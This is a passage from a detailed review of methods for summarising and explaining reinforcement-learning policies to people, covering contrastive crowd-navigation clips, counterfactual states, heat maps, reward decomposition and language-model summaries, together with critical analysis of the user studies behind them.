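The robots steer with DS-RNN, a neural network for moving through crowds. Liu, Chang and colleagues trained it in a simulated space 12 metres square, seen from above, with people represented as circles (*Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). At each step, the network outputs the robot's desired speed along the x and y axes.

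DISAGREEMENTS can't handle continuous actions like these. If one crowd robot chooses a speed of 0.812 metres a second and the other 0.813, they have chosen different actions, so almost every state on the journey would count as a disagreement.

Du and colleagues object to fixing this by ignoring differences below some tolerance, because the choice of tolerance can greatly affect the summary and someone has to tune it by hand for each application. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 metres a second, and one robot always steers to the left 0.05 metres a second faster than the other. The algorithm would never flag a disagreement, yet after 20 seconds the robots would be a metre apart, enough to pass a pedestrian on opposite sides. With a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm would flag this, but it would also flag every small wobble that cancels out a moment later. No tolerance chosen for speeds would suit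 a robot arm whose actions are joint angles.

DISAGREEMENTS may also have to run for a long time before a revealing situation arises, such as a group of people cutting across the leading robot's path.

### From finding failures to finding differences

Du and colleagues borrow their solution from adaptive stress testing, a way of finding rare failures in simulation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. A learning program controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no warning to follow. It received a reward for a near-collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If there was no near-collision, it received a penalty, which was smaller the closer the aircraft had come. It also received more reward for likely manoeuvres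 than for unlikely ones. The program searched 100 encounters and found a near-collision in 18.

In a differential version of the method, Lee and colleagues ran two simulations in parallel, one with the new system and one with its predecessor. They rewarded the program for making the new system fail while the old one succeeded.

Du and colleagues keep the parallel simulations but reward the program for any difference between the two robots. At each step, the program chooses one set of crowd movements and sends it to both simulations, and each robot then moves according to its own policy. Since nothing else in the simulations is random, the robots face the same crowd throughout, and anyone can replay the journey from the list of crowd movements. Du's dissertation, *Autonomous system safety* (2023), presents failure search and contrastive summaries as two uses of similar search techniques.

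The crowds can stay identical only if people ignore the robots. Otherwise, someone might step aside for one robot and not for the other. Liu and colleagues had already made their simulated people ignore the robot during training, to stop it from learning to force its way through. Having people ignore the robots makes the robots easier to compare, but viewers can't see whether people would have to move out of a robot's way.

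### Scoring a journey

At each step, the algorithm measures how much the robots' actions differ. It subtracts one action from the other, squares each component and adds up the squares:

$$d_a=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(a^{(1)}_i-a^{(2)}_i\right)^2$$

Here $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$ are the two robots' actions and $m$ is the number of components, which is two for these robots. Suppose the first robot chooses (1, 0), which means 1 metre a second along the x axis and no movement along the y axis, and the second chooses (0.6, 0.3):

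$$d_a=(1-0.6)^2+(0-0.3)^2=0.16+0.09=0.25$$

No threshold is necessary, because a tiny difference adds only a tiny amount to the score. Squaring also makes large differences count for more, so doubling the gap between the actions would raise the score from 0.25 to 1.

Differences between actions are not enough, as Du and colleagues show with two robots that always do the opposite of each other, alternating between an action and its reverse. If one robot shuffles right and left at 0.5 metres a second while the other shuffles left and right, with each step lasting a quarter of a second, their velocities differ by 1 metre a second at every step. This gives the largest score of any example in this section. But the robots are never more than 25 centimetres apart and return to their starting points after every second step, so a viewer would see two robots jittering on the spot.

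The algorithm therefore adds the squared difference between the robots' states at the end of the journey, $d_s$, which it calculates in the same way. The full reward is:

$$R=\begin{cases}\alpha\,d_s & \text{if either robot has reached a goal state}\\ \beta\,h & \text{if time has run out and neither has}\\ d_a & \text{at every step before that}\end{cases}$$

The term $h$ is an optional hint to guide the search, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the ending counts. The table compares the shuffling robots with two robots that drift apart, one veering left and the other right, each at 0.2 metres a second. It covers ten steps and counts only the robots' positions in the final state.

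| Robots | Action difference per step | Total over ten steps | Final distance apart | Score with the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling in opposite directions | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0 m | 10.0 |
| Drifting apart | 0.16 | 1.6 | 1 m | 1.6 + α |

The drifting robots, which look much more different on screen, score higher only if $\alpha$ is above 8.4. So an engineer still has to tune the method by hand, choosing $\alpha$ instead of a tolerance, and Du and colleagues do not report the value they used. A poor choice of $\alpha$ is probably less harmful than a poor choice of tolerance, though, because it changes the ranking of journeys but does not stop the algorithm from detecting small differences.

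The formula gives a reward equal to the state difference when one robot arrives, and this difference is large if the other robot is still far away. The search therefore favours journeys in which one robot finishes while the other is stuck in the crowd or has taken a long detour. People should find it easy to pick a winner from a clip of such a journey.

### Searching through the crowd's movements

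A crowd can move in far too many ways to try them all. If each of ten people could only go straight on, left or right, there would be 59,049 combinations at every step, and about $10^{95}$ over 20 steps. Du and colleagues explore them with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games.

The tree's root is the start of the journey. Each branch is one choice of crowd movement, and it leads to a new point from which further choices branch off. The search builds this tree gradually by simulating one journey after another:

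1. Starting at the root, it follows the branches that look most promising until it reaches a point it hasn't visited before.
2. It adds that point to the tree.
3. It finishes the journey with random crowd movements.
4. It adds up the rewards and uses the total to update the average score of every branch it followed.

"Most promising" can't just mean the highest average so far, because a good branch may have had one unlucky trial. The standard rule, as Lee and colleagues give it, adds a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried:

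$$\bar{Q}(x)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_x}}$$

In this formula, $\bar{Q}(x)$ is the average score after crowd movement $x$, $N$ is the number of visits to the current point, $n_x$ is the number of times the search has tried $x$ there, and $c$ sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose it has visited a point 100 times and $c$ is 1:

| Crowd movement | Times tried | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
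| Everyone walks straight on | 60 | 5.0 | 0.28 | 5.28 |
| A gap closes on the left | 35 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 3.36 |
| A gap opens on the right | 5 | 4.5 | 0.96 | 5.46 |

The search tries the gap on the right next, although this option has a lower average than walking straight on. If the result is poor, the average falls, the bonus shrinks and the search returns to the first option. Over many journeys, it concentrates on crowds that reveal differences between the robots.

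The best journey may well have scored highest because of the random movements in step 3, which the tree doesn't record. Du and colleagues therefore keep a separate list of the $K$ highest-scoring journeys. They add each new journey to the list and, if it then holds more than $K$, remove the lowest-scoring one. The list can fill up with near-copies of one journey, the problem that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV addresses, but this didn't affect the experiment, which used only the top journey from each search.

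Each pair of robots needs its own search, so three robots need three and ten robots would need 45.

### The algorithm does not look for critical states

Du and colleagues' algorithm maximises the difference between two robots. It does not measure how much the choice of action matters in a state, whether with Q-values or otherwise. A journey can therefore score highly without any critical states if one robot is slower than the other, and a state in which both robots narrowly avoid a collision by the same manoeuvre adds nothing to the score. Habibian and colleagues misdescribe the algorithm when they cite it, together with Amir and Amir, for trajectories that pass through "as many of these critical states as possible".

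The description better fits *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023), which did reward a search for passing through critical states. Du and Driggs-Campbell wanted to find crashes of a self-driving car on a simulated three-lane highway, preferably ones that followed a lot of dangerous driving. In one version, the reward was the gap between the car's best and average Q-values, the formula that Huang and colleagues used.

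This worked only slightly better than a simple rule based on the distance to the vehicle in front. Du and Driggs-Campbell explain why a wide gap in Q-values is a poor sign of danger. A car that follows another at a safe distance, with traffic on both sides, has one good action and several that would cause a crash, so its state counts as critical even though nothing dangerous is happening. When a crash has become unavoidable, all the actions are about equally bad, so the most dangerous state does not count as critical.

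Results were better when people labelled states as dangerous or safe and a neural network learned to imitate the labels. In one of two set-ups, the median share of unsafe states in the crashes, measured against a separate set of formal driving rules, rose from 21 per cent with the distance rule to 32 per cent with the network. A summary based on the robot's Q-values may therefore show many tense but harmless moments and stop just before the crash. A clip that runs to the end of the journey would at least show the crash.

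The crowd-navigation clips provide context by showing a whole journey instead of a few states around a chosen moment. Viewers see how each robot got into difficulty and whether it recovered. But the clips don't mark any moment as decisive, and a long journey could contain a lot of uneventful driving.

### Forty people compare three robots

Du and colleagues made three robots by saving one DS-RNN policy at different points in its training:

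| Robot | Training steps | Mean reward per journey |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 5.0 million | 10.0 |
| Middle | 7.4 million | 16.5 |
| Best | 12 million | 21.5 |

In training, Liu and colleagues gave a robot 10 points for reaching its goal and 2 points for every metre of progress towards it. A collision lost the robot 20 points and ended the journey. If the rewards in the table follow the same rule, colliding instead of arriving lowers a robot's reward by at least 30 points. The 5-point gap between the middle and best robots could then come from at most one extra collision in every six journeys. Someone who watched one random journey by each robot would most likely see both arrive safely.

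The crowd had ten people. The robots crossed from the bottom left to the top right in one scenario, and from the top left to the bottom right in the other. With three pairs of robots in each scenario, there were six clips. For comparison, Du and colleagues made another six by choosing the crowd's movements at random. These clips also showed both robots' complete journeys, so the two sets differed only in how the crowd's movements were chosen. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of that choice better than the Frogger study of DISAGREEMENTS, where the display changed as well.

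Forty people recruited on Mechanical Turk took part for a fixed payment of $4. First they watched clips of one pair at a time and chose the better robot. Then they watched clips of all three pairs, with new start and goal positions, and ranked the robots. Each kind of clip received 120 pairwise answers and 40 rankings, so everyone probably judged both kinds.

| Task | Clips from the search | Random crowds | Guessing |
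|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two robots | 95% correct (114 of 120) | 54.17% correct (65 of 120) | 50% |
| Ranking all three robots | 65% correct (26 of 40) | 30% correct (12 of 40) | about 17% |

Du and colleagues report no significance tests, but the pairwise difference is too large to be explained by who happened to take part. With random crowds, people did barely better than chance, even though they saw complete journeys, in context, with the robots side by side. Context was evidently not enough for people to identify the better robot when the journey itself showed little of how the robots differed.

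The ranking results are weaker than they look. Anyone who judges all three pairs correctly can also rank the robots correctly. If people had judged each pair with 95 per cent accuracy and made independent errors, about 86 per cent would have ranked the robots correctly, but only 65 per cent did. They may have struggled to keep track of three robots identified only by number across several clips, or one of the clips in the second part may have been less clear. Du and colleagues suggest running all the robots through a single simulation, which might convey the overall ranking better.

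### Easy choices and wrong answers

After each pairwise choice, participants rated its difficulty on a nine-point scale. For clips from the search, they rated 56 per cent of choices "Very Easy" and none "Very Hard". For random crowds, they rated 28 per cent "Very Easy" and 8 per cent "Very Hard", although they got nearly half of all the random-crowd choices wrong. As with HIGHLIGHTS, how certain participants felt was not a good guide to their accuracy.

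Participants also said whether it had been easy to tell apart the robots they had ranked next to each other:

| Robots, in the participant's own ranking | Agreed it was easy, clips from the search | Agreed it was easy, random crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Worst and middle | about 70% | 80% |
| Middle and best | about 80% | 35% |

Du and colleagues conclude that watching ordinary journeys becomes less useful as robots improve, because good robots behave alike in most situations. This is plausible, and it would make a search more valuable for finished robots than for half-trained ones. But participants were asked about the robots they themselves had ranked middle and best, and 70 per cent of the rankings from random crowds were wrong. Some people who found those two robots hard to tell apart may therefore not have been thinking of the actual middle and best robots. The paper does not report accuracy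 for each pair, which would be better evidence.

### A handful of clips

The 120 pairwise answers for each method all came from the same few clips, so they do not amount to 120 tests of the method. The search supplied only one clip for each pair and starting point. If another run of the search had found a more confusing journey for one pair, accuracy could have been a good deal lower. Likewise, one lucky clip could have raised accuracy for the random crowds.

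Luck matters more here because the reward is equally high whether the better robot arrives while the worse one is stuck or the other way round. The differential search of Lee and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because its user specifies which system should fail. Someone choosing a robot could run such a search in both directions and watch both results. If it easily found both a journey where only the first robot arrived and one where only the second did, the buyer would at least know not to trust a single clip.

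The crowds may also move in unlikely ways, because the reward that Du and colleagues use has no term for likelihood. The search can make ten people close ranks in front of one robot just as the other passes, and the viewer cannot tell how rarely real crowds do that. Even though Lee and colleagues reward likely events, their search found near-collisions that would hardly ever happen, such as one in which one aircraft turned unusually sharply while the other descended fast. Adding a likelihood term would also require a model of how likely each crowd movement is, and Du and Driggs-Campbell point out that such a model can be hard to build when the road users or pedestrians influence one another.

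The study also didn't compare these clips with any other kind of summary. HIGHLIGHTS would have needed some adaptation, because DS-RNN learns the value of each state but has no Q-values for individual actions. DISAGREEMENTS would have needed a tolerance. A still image would have been simple to include, and it might have done well. If the search produces journeys in which one robot has arrived and the other hasn't, the final frame might be all that viewers need. Without a still-image comparison, the 95 per cent can't be credited to the journey before the final frame.

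Finally, the robots in the clips were simulated. Liu and colleagues did transfer a DS-RNN policy to a TurtleBot 2i, a small wheeled robot, and ran it among real people. A person standing next to that robot would see it slow down, hesitate or turn, but would not have the overhead view of the whole crowd.

### Later work

No later experiment seems to have retested these clips. The closest is the coloured-ball study by Solomon and colleagues, which favoured contrasting boards. Its result is less striking but easier to trust, because the study had more participants and many more situations.

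It also measured the results of people's choices. After five rounds, the agents of participants who had seen the most contrasting boards scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for those who had seen random boards (p = 0.037). Participants then decided whether to play the next round themselves or let their agent play it, with a bonus that depended on the score. Those who relied on their agent had significantly better agents than those who didn't, but only among participants who had seen contrasting boards (p = 0.006). The agents moved on a grid with four possible actions, so the study adds no evidence about continuous control.

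*REACT* (2024) applies a similar search to a single policy. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best starting positions found so far for the agent and its target. It scores a demonstration partly by how much it differs from the others in the set, which should prevent the near-copies that Du and colleagues' list allows. In grid worlds and a continuous robot-control task, the demonstrations were more varied than those from random starting positions. The researchers deliberately did not test whether REACT's demonstrations help people.

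A follow-up, *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds a fidelity score, a statistical estimate of how well a set of demonstrations represents everything the policy does. In continuous control tasks, searching directly for a high fidelity score sometimes produced more representative sets than using *REACT*'s own scoring rule. Du and colleagues' clips would probably score poorly, because their search picks the journeys on which two robots differ most, even if those journeys are untypical of either robot.

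## When clips mislead people about new situations

Suppose the chair-assembly arm learned its task with the loose legs always lying on its left. It fits them well and never has to reach to the right. A buyer who keeps the legs on the right could watch every recording of the robot without learning what it will do there. HIGHLIGHTS can't show this behaviour either, because it selects from states the policy reaches on its own.

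Frost and colleagues illustrate the problem with a policy that always starts in the top-left of four connected rooms. A well-trained policy may take almost the same route to the goal every time, so it may never enter some of the other rooms. If it later starts in one of those rooms, its past trajectories contain nothing relevant.

Letting viewers choose the clips would not help either. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that finds clips matching a viewer's description, such as a car that starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. The system helped people find an agent's faults, but it searches existing recordings, so a request for a room the policy has never entered would find nothing. An empty result might at least make the viewer suspicious.

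### Steering the policy somewhere unfamiliar

Frost and colleagues create the missing recordings in simulation:

1. They run the policy in its training environment and pause it at a random moment.
2. A second policy, the exploratory policy, takes over for a fixed number of steps and steers the robot somewhere it doesn't usually go.
3. The original policy takes control again and continues until the attempt ends.
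4. People watch a video of what the original policy does from the unfamiliar state.

The researchers call this a counterfactual state, because the video shows what the policy would do if it had ended up there.

Steering the robot to a state guarantees that the robot can reach it. Placing the robot in a random state would be simpler, but many random states are impossible, such as one where a chair leg overlaps the table. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) draws this distinction by sorting states into three kinds. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy. Off-policy states are those only some other policy would reach, and unreachable states are those no policy would reach from the usual start.

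Witty and colleagues also used an early form of steering. They let agents play Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man, made them take 10 or 20 random actions, and then let them continue. The standard agent consistently overestimated its future reward in off-policy and unreachable states. This could be a problem for any method that selects clips by Q-values, because those estimates may be least accurate in the situations viewers know least about.

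The case for steering rests on how a trajectory $\tau$ comes about:

$$p(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The three factors are the probability of the starting state, the policy's choice of each action, and the result of that action. If only the first changes, the clips will be typical of the robot's future behaviour as long as the exploratory policy leaves the robot in each state as often as it will start there.

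People usually don't know the future starting positions, so Frost and colleagues aim to cover all reachable states equally. Someone who expects only small changes could limit the detours to states near the usual route. The method would probably fail if actions had different effects in every state, for example if every part the arm handled became slippery. The researchers expect it to work when a change affects only a few states, but they tested only changes to the starting position.

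### Four rooms and ten clips

Frost and colleagues trained a policy to reach a goal in a simple grid with four rooms. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, showed each person ten clips and then asked ten questions. Some people saw randomly chosen trajectories. Others saw trajectories that each contained one of the policy's ten lowest-entropy states, a common sign of a critical state. In both sets of clips, the policy started in the top-left room and never entered the room used in the first task. The remaining people saw the policy continue from counterfactual states, some of which were in that room.

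In the first task, people watched the policy start in a room from which it usually fails, then picked its true continuation from three videos. The other two videos showed policies the researchers had designed by hand, one that always reached the goal and one that failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, people predicted whether the policy would succeed from a given position.

| Clips | Picked the true continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
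|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 4% (10 people) | 63.15% (19 people) |
| Trajectories containing critical states | 14.58% (10 people) | 64.11% (17 people) |
| Trajectories from counterfactual states | 36.38% (10 people) | 69.04% (21 people) |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 50% |

In the first task, counterfactual states led to significantly better answers than either alternative (p < 0.05). But accuracy with them was only 36.38 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the clips seem to have prevented a mistake without teaching people to recognise the policy's behaviour. The differences in the second task were not significant.

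### How successful clips lead to wrong answers

People who had seen no clips could expect to get a third of the continuations right by guessing. Those who had watched ten random trajectories did far worse, so they had probably learned something that led them to a wrong answer.

Viewers most likely conclude from the clips that the robot reaches its goal. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. To someone who assumes this, the video in which the robot always succeeds looks like the obvious choice, and the true continuation looks like it shows a different robot.

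If viewers who expected success always chose the successful video and the rest guessed, an accuracy of 4 per cent would mean that about 88 per cent of viewers expected success, and 14.58 per cent would mean that about 56 per cent did. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Frost and colleagues do not report which wrong videos people chose.

It would also mean that sensible reasoning led people to wrong predictions. On the coloured grid that Lage and colleagues used, people who worked out the agent's goal predicted its actions best. In the four rooms, a viewer who correctly identifies the goal will expect the policy to head for it from anywhere, but the policy has only learned to get there from one room.

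The low scores depend partly on which wrong answers were offered. If both false videos had shown failures, people who expected success would have had no obvious choice and might have scored close to a third. Still, a buyer deciding whether a robot will cope in a new place faces much the same temptation to expect success.

With ten people per condition, the results are also fragile. Everyone answered several questions about the same policy, so one wrong idea could spoil all of a person's answers. A cautious check is to count each person as a single guess. Ten random guesses would all be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the 4 per cent. But one or no correct guesses out of ten would occur about 10 per cent of the time, so the evidence that critical states misled people is much weaker. (Some answers also seem to be missing, since ten people answering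 ten questions each could not produce an average of 14.58 or 36.38 per cent.)

The people who saw critical states saw them within whole trajectories, the kind of context that trajectory-based explanations are supposed to provide, but they still made the mistake. We can't tell whether this context made the mistake worse, because nobody saw the same states as stills.

The scores in the second task look better than they are. Frost and colleagues used two policies, one that could succeed only from the top-left room and another only from the bottom-right, and asked participants to predict success or failure from all four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than participants in any of the three conditions.

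Clips can also make a robot look worse than it would be in a new situation. The policy that works only from the bottom-right room would fail repeatedly in its ordinary clips, which start in the top-left. A buyer who planned to use the robot only in the bottom-right room might wrongly reject it.

### A grid is easy to explore

Frost and colleagues programmed the exploratory policy in this experiment rather than training it. It picked a reachable position at random and walked there, which is easy on a small grid. They did this to test whether varied states help people without also testing an exploration algorithm, so the hardest part of using the method on a robot remains untested.

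If the four rooms are about equally large, ten random positions will include two or three in each, on average. A robot arm with seven joints and ten possible positions for each joint has ten million poses, not counting the possible positions of the chair parts. Ten random clips would mostly show the arm in poses that never arise at work, so someone would have to choose which unfamiliar situations to show.

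One option is to look for failures. *RoboMD* (2024) trains a program to search for conditions in which a robot's policy for handling objects fails. Clips of these failures would show viewers that the policy has limits, but showing only failures could make a good robot look useless.

Another option is to generate the unfamiliar scene. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used an image editor to add new objects to a robot's camera view. A video model then predicted what the cameras would see as the policy acted. In one example, the researchers instructed the policy to put a pink brush in a bowl, but it went for a more familiar banana. Steering the robot could not have produced this test, because no action it takes will make a brush appear. The scene is unreachable by Witty and colleagues' definition, although it could easily occur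 in a kitchen.

The team recreated such scenes with real robots. For its best policy, predicted and actual success rates across different kinds of change were strongly correlated (0.86), but the predicted rates were too low. A buyer could therefore use these videos to learn which changes reduce success the most, but a failure in one video doesn't prove that the real robot would fail.

### Learning from wrong paths

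Showing people different clips is not the only way to prepare them for new situations. Teachers sometimes give pupils an incorrect solution and ask them to explain and correct it, which seems to help them remember the material. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis dated May 2025, tried this with the policies of two simulated robots:

- A taxi robot collects a package and delivers it on a grid of four by three squares. Each action costs a point, mud costs extra, and recharging stations earn points.
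- A skateboard robot has to reach a destination on a grid of six by five squares. It can sometimes pick up a skateboard, which makes each later move cheaper.

Plain shapes stood in for the mud and the other features, so people had to learn from demonstrations what each was worth. Between demonstrations, they practised on new grids. Everyone practised on the same grids and saw the correct path after a wrong answer, but the exercises differed:

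| Condition | Exercise | People in first test | People in delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Predict the robot's path | 14 | 12 |
| Self-explanation | Predict the path and explain the reasoning in writing | 13 | 8 |
| Erroneous examples | Explain what is wrong with an incorrect path, then give the correct path and explain it | 12 | 10 |

The incorrect paths came from common mistakes by participants in an earlier study. They show what people wrongly expect the robot to do, rather than actual robot failures.

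Everyone then predicted the robots' paths on unseen grids, once immediately and again 24 to 36 hours later. The number of correct paths did not differ significantly between the conditions in the first test (p = 0.528) or the delayed one (p = 0.873). Regret, the number of points by which a person's path fell short of the best one, did not differ significantly either. In the first test, people predicted the taxi significantly better than the skateboard robot (p = 0.015).

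The thesis suggests that both new exercises improve memory of the policy, because people who did them got more paths right in the delayed test than in the first, while the control participants got fewer right. But this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.590). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation condition did not return for the delayed test, compared with two of the 14 control participants. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per condition, and perhaps 40.

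*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) used the same lessons in a larger study. It compared three ways of teaching, with 68 people in each condition and six unseen grids per robot. People who only watched demonstrations had an average regret of 0.42. The average was 0.29 for people who also took practice tests with corrections, and 0.24 for those who were also given extra demonstrations and tests after each mistake. Only the difference between 0.42 and 0.24 was significant (p = 0.027), and most of it came from the harder skateboard task. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly.

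All of Narayan's participants, including the controls, already had practice tests with corrections. This probably made the measurable benefit of the new exercises smaller than it would have been if the controls had seen only demonstrations.

Neither study solves the problem that Frost and colleagues found, because the taxi and skateboard robots take the best path on every grid. Someone who works out the penalty for mud can plan a route on a new grid and expect the robot to follow it. Most of Narayan's participants who wrote explanations reasoned about penalties and rewards, and those who did generally made the best predictions. The same reasoning would lead them to expect a policy to succeed outside its usual room even if it fails there.

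### Telling people the odds

If people can't tell from clips where a robot will fail, telling them how likely it is to succeed might help. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, using real robot arms doing 16 tasks, mostly in kitchens. They recruited 112 people and analysed the answers of 101. Before watching each attempt, participants saw a still of the robot and up to four pieces of written information: an estimated success rate for the task, a likely way of failing, and the same two facts about a similar task.

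Only the estimated success rate for the task itself significantly improved predictions, to 61.9 per cent correct. The success rate on a similar task did not, although 84 per cent of people called it useful. Nineteen participants said its value depended on how similar the tasks were, and viewers of a clip have to judge that similarity too.

Even 61.9 per cent is slightly lower than the score someone would have got by always predicting success, since the robots succeeded about 66 per cent of the time on average. The measure is rough, because the researchers inferred predictions from ratings of confidence and counted a neutral rating as a prediction of failure. The robots' "estimates" were actually their real success rates. A robot that had to make its own estimate in an unfamiliar situation might be far too optimistic, as the Amidar agent was.

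## Adding reasons and written summaries to the clips

Neither a success rate nor a clip shows why a robot acts as it does. Suppose the chair-assembly arm lifts a leg, puts it back on the table and picks it up again. It may be correcting a poor grip or repeating a pointless habit it has learned. Viewers have to guess which, and their guess affects whether they expect the arm to cope with a slippery leg. Researchers have tried adding heat maps, charts of expected rewards and written text to clips, and have tested most of these additions on people.

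### Heat maps over HIGHLIGHTS clips

Huber and colleagues selected moments from Pac-Man games with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, then added standard saliency maps to the clips, colouring green the parts of the screen that had contributed strongly to the agent's decisions.

Their technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network, dividing the value among the neurons that produced it. Suppose one neuron's share is 6, and three neurons in the layer below contributed to it in the ratio 3:2:1. The usual rule gives them 3, 2 and 1. The division continues down to the pixels, whose scores add up to the original Q-value. In Pac-Man, the usual rule highlighted a large area of the maze, so Huber and colleagues changed it in most of the image-processing layers to give the whole share to the strongest contributor. The resulting maps mostly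 highlight the area around Pac-Man.

The 133 participants saw three agents. One had learned from the normal game score, one had received rewards only for eating power pellets, and one had received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. Participants picked up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in writing. They then chose the better player from each pair. About 33 people saw each kind of summary:

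| Summary | Better player chosen | Score for picking the right objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with heat maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with heat maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Without heat maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved both the choice of player (p = 0.014) and the choice of objects (p = 0.008). With heat maps on both kinds of clip, it still significantly improved the choice of objects (p = 0.00003), but not the choice of player (p = 0.18).

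Adding heat maps did not significantly improve either result. The improvement was closest to significant when people chose between players using random clips (p = 0.062). With the same clips, however, people who saw heat maps did worse at picking objects. The researchers tested only for improvement, so they did not flag this drop. A test for a change in either direction would have given the drop a p-value of roughly 0.07.

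The best evidence for the heat maps comes from the written descriptions. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score was 2.13 with heat maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mainly because more of those who saw heat maps wrote that the agent attended to Pac-Man's surroundings. The marking scheme gave a point for that observation, which the green area makes almost obvious. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without heat maps, were better at naming the agents' goals.

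So the heat maps did little to explain the agents' purposes. They may not explain individual actions well either. The researchers found that the maps hardly depended on which action they were supposed to explain, and a map that looks much the same for "left" and "right" can't show why Pac-Man went left.

Video made the maps harder to use. The clips ran at 30 frames a second and the agent made a new decision every four frames, so the green areas shifted constantly, even though the researchers blended each map into the next. People mentioned the green areas in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their choice of objects. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what to look at.

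People who had studied or researched AI seemed to benefit more from the heat maps. When shown HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, they chose the better player in an average of 2.5 of 3 comparisons with heat maps and 1.6 without them. But each condition had only four or five such people, so this is only weak evidence that heat maps suit engineers better than buyers.

### Splitting a Q-value into its parts

Septon and colleagues replaced the heat maps with reward decomposition, which divides a Q-value according to where the expected reward comes from:

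$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Each $c$ is one kind of reward, such as the reward for speed or for driving in the right-hand lane. The network learns a separate Q-value for each kind, and the agent picks the action with the highest sum. For example, two cars might both move to the right at the same point on a highway:

| Car | From speeding up | From being in the right-hand lane | From changing lanes | Q-value of moving right |
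|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Clips of the two cars would show the same manoeuvre, but the chart shows that car A moves to the right-hand lane to be in that lane, while car B moves there to drive faster. If the right-hand lane were full of lorries, car B would probably stay out of it.

The agent uses these numbers to choose its actions, whereas a heat map is constructed afterwards. But engineers must build the decomposition into the training, so they can't add it to a finished robot. It also needs a reward with meaningful parts, and the success-or-failure reward that Xu and colleagues used has no obvious ones.

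Septon and colleagues tested the charts on 127 people with a highway driving game and on 159 with Pac-Man. The four cars had different priorities, and one earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or whether it gave them equal priority.

As with the heat maps, there were four kinds of summary, showing important or random states with or without charts. The charts appeared beside stills rather than clips, partly because Huber and colleagues had found that moving heat maps were hard to follow. The results were almost the opposite of Huber and colleagues' results. Charts helped significantly with both important and random states, on the highway (p = 0.018 and p = 0.014) and in Pac-Man (p < 0.001 for both). When people had charts, the choice between important and random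 states made no significant difference in either game.

Choosing important states may still have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. The researchers give two examples:

| Agent | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS clips | Random stills with charts | HIGHLIGHTS stills with charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that slightly prefers speeding up to changing lanes | 18% correct | 26% | 44% | 55% |
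| Pac-Man that slightly prefers eating ghosts to ordinary pellets | 12% correct | 30% | 20% | 31% |

For the ghost-eating agent, clips of important states did as well as stills of the same states shown with charts. But the researchers picked these two cases out of the overall results, and the margins of error are wide.

The main result is weaker than it looks because the test favoured the charts. People had to say which reward mattered most to the agent, and the chart showed the rewards as bars of different heights. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have fitted the task too well. In Pac-Man, the researchers based the answer key on the Q-values and actions they had observed from each agent over several games, so a viewer who read the bars carefully was likely to agree with it. The study did not test whether charts help people predict what an agent will do next or notice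 when it is about to fail.

### Turning fifty attempts into a page of text

A chart covers one moment, so viewers still have to work out the overall pattern from five or eight examples. *From Actions to Words*, the later version of the *SySLLM* paper by Admoni and colleagues, gives this job to a large language model:

1. The agent makes a number of attempts at its task, usually 50. At every step, a program writes a caption for what the agent observes and what it does, for instance that a locked door is ahead, a key is to the left and the agent turns left.
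2. The language model receives the captions, the rewards, a description of the task and instructions to look for recurring behaviour. If the captions are too long, the model summarises them in batches and then summarises the summaries.
3. The model writes several versions. The system converts each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages the lists and picks a version at a middling distance from the average. The closest versions tend to be too general and the most distant ones too specific.

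The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations behind current models, so some of the mistakes below may now be less common.

They tried the method on agents in simple grid worlds and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In one grid world, an agent has to find a key and unlock a door. The summary of an agent that could see only a 3-by-3 area described it as following the wall on its right until it met an obstacle. A viewer would probably need several clips to notice that habit.

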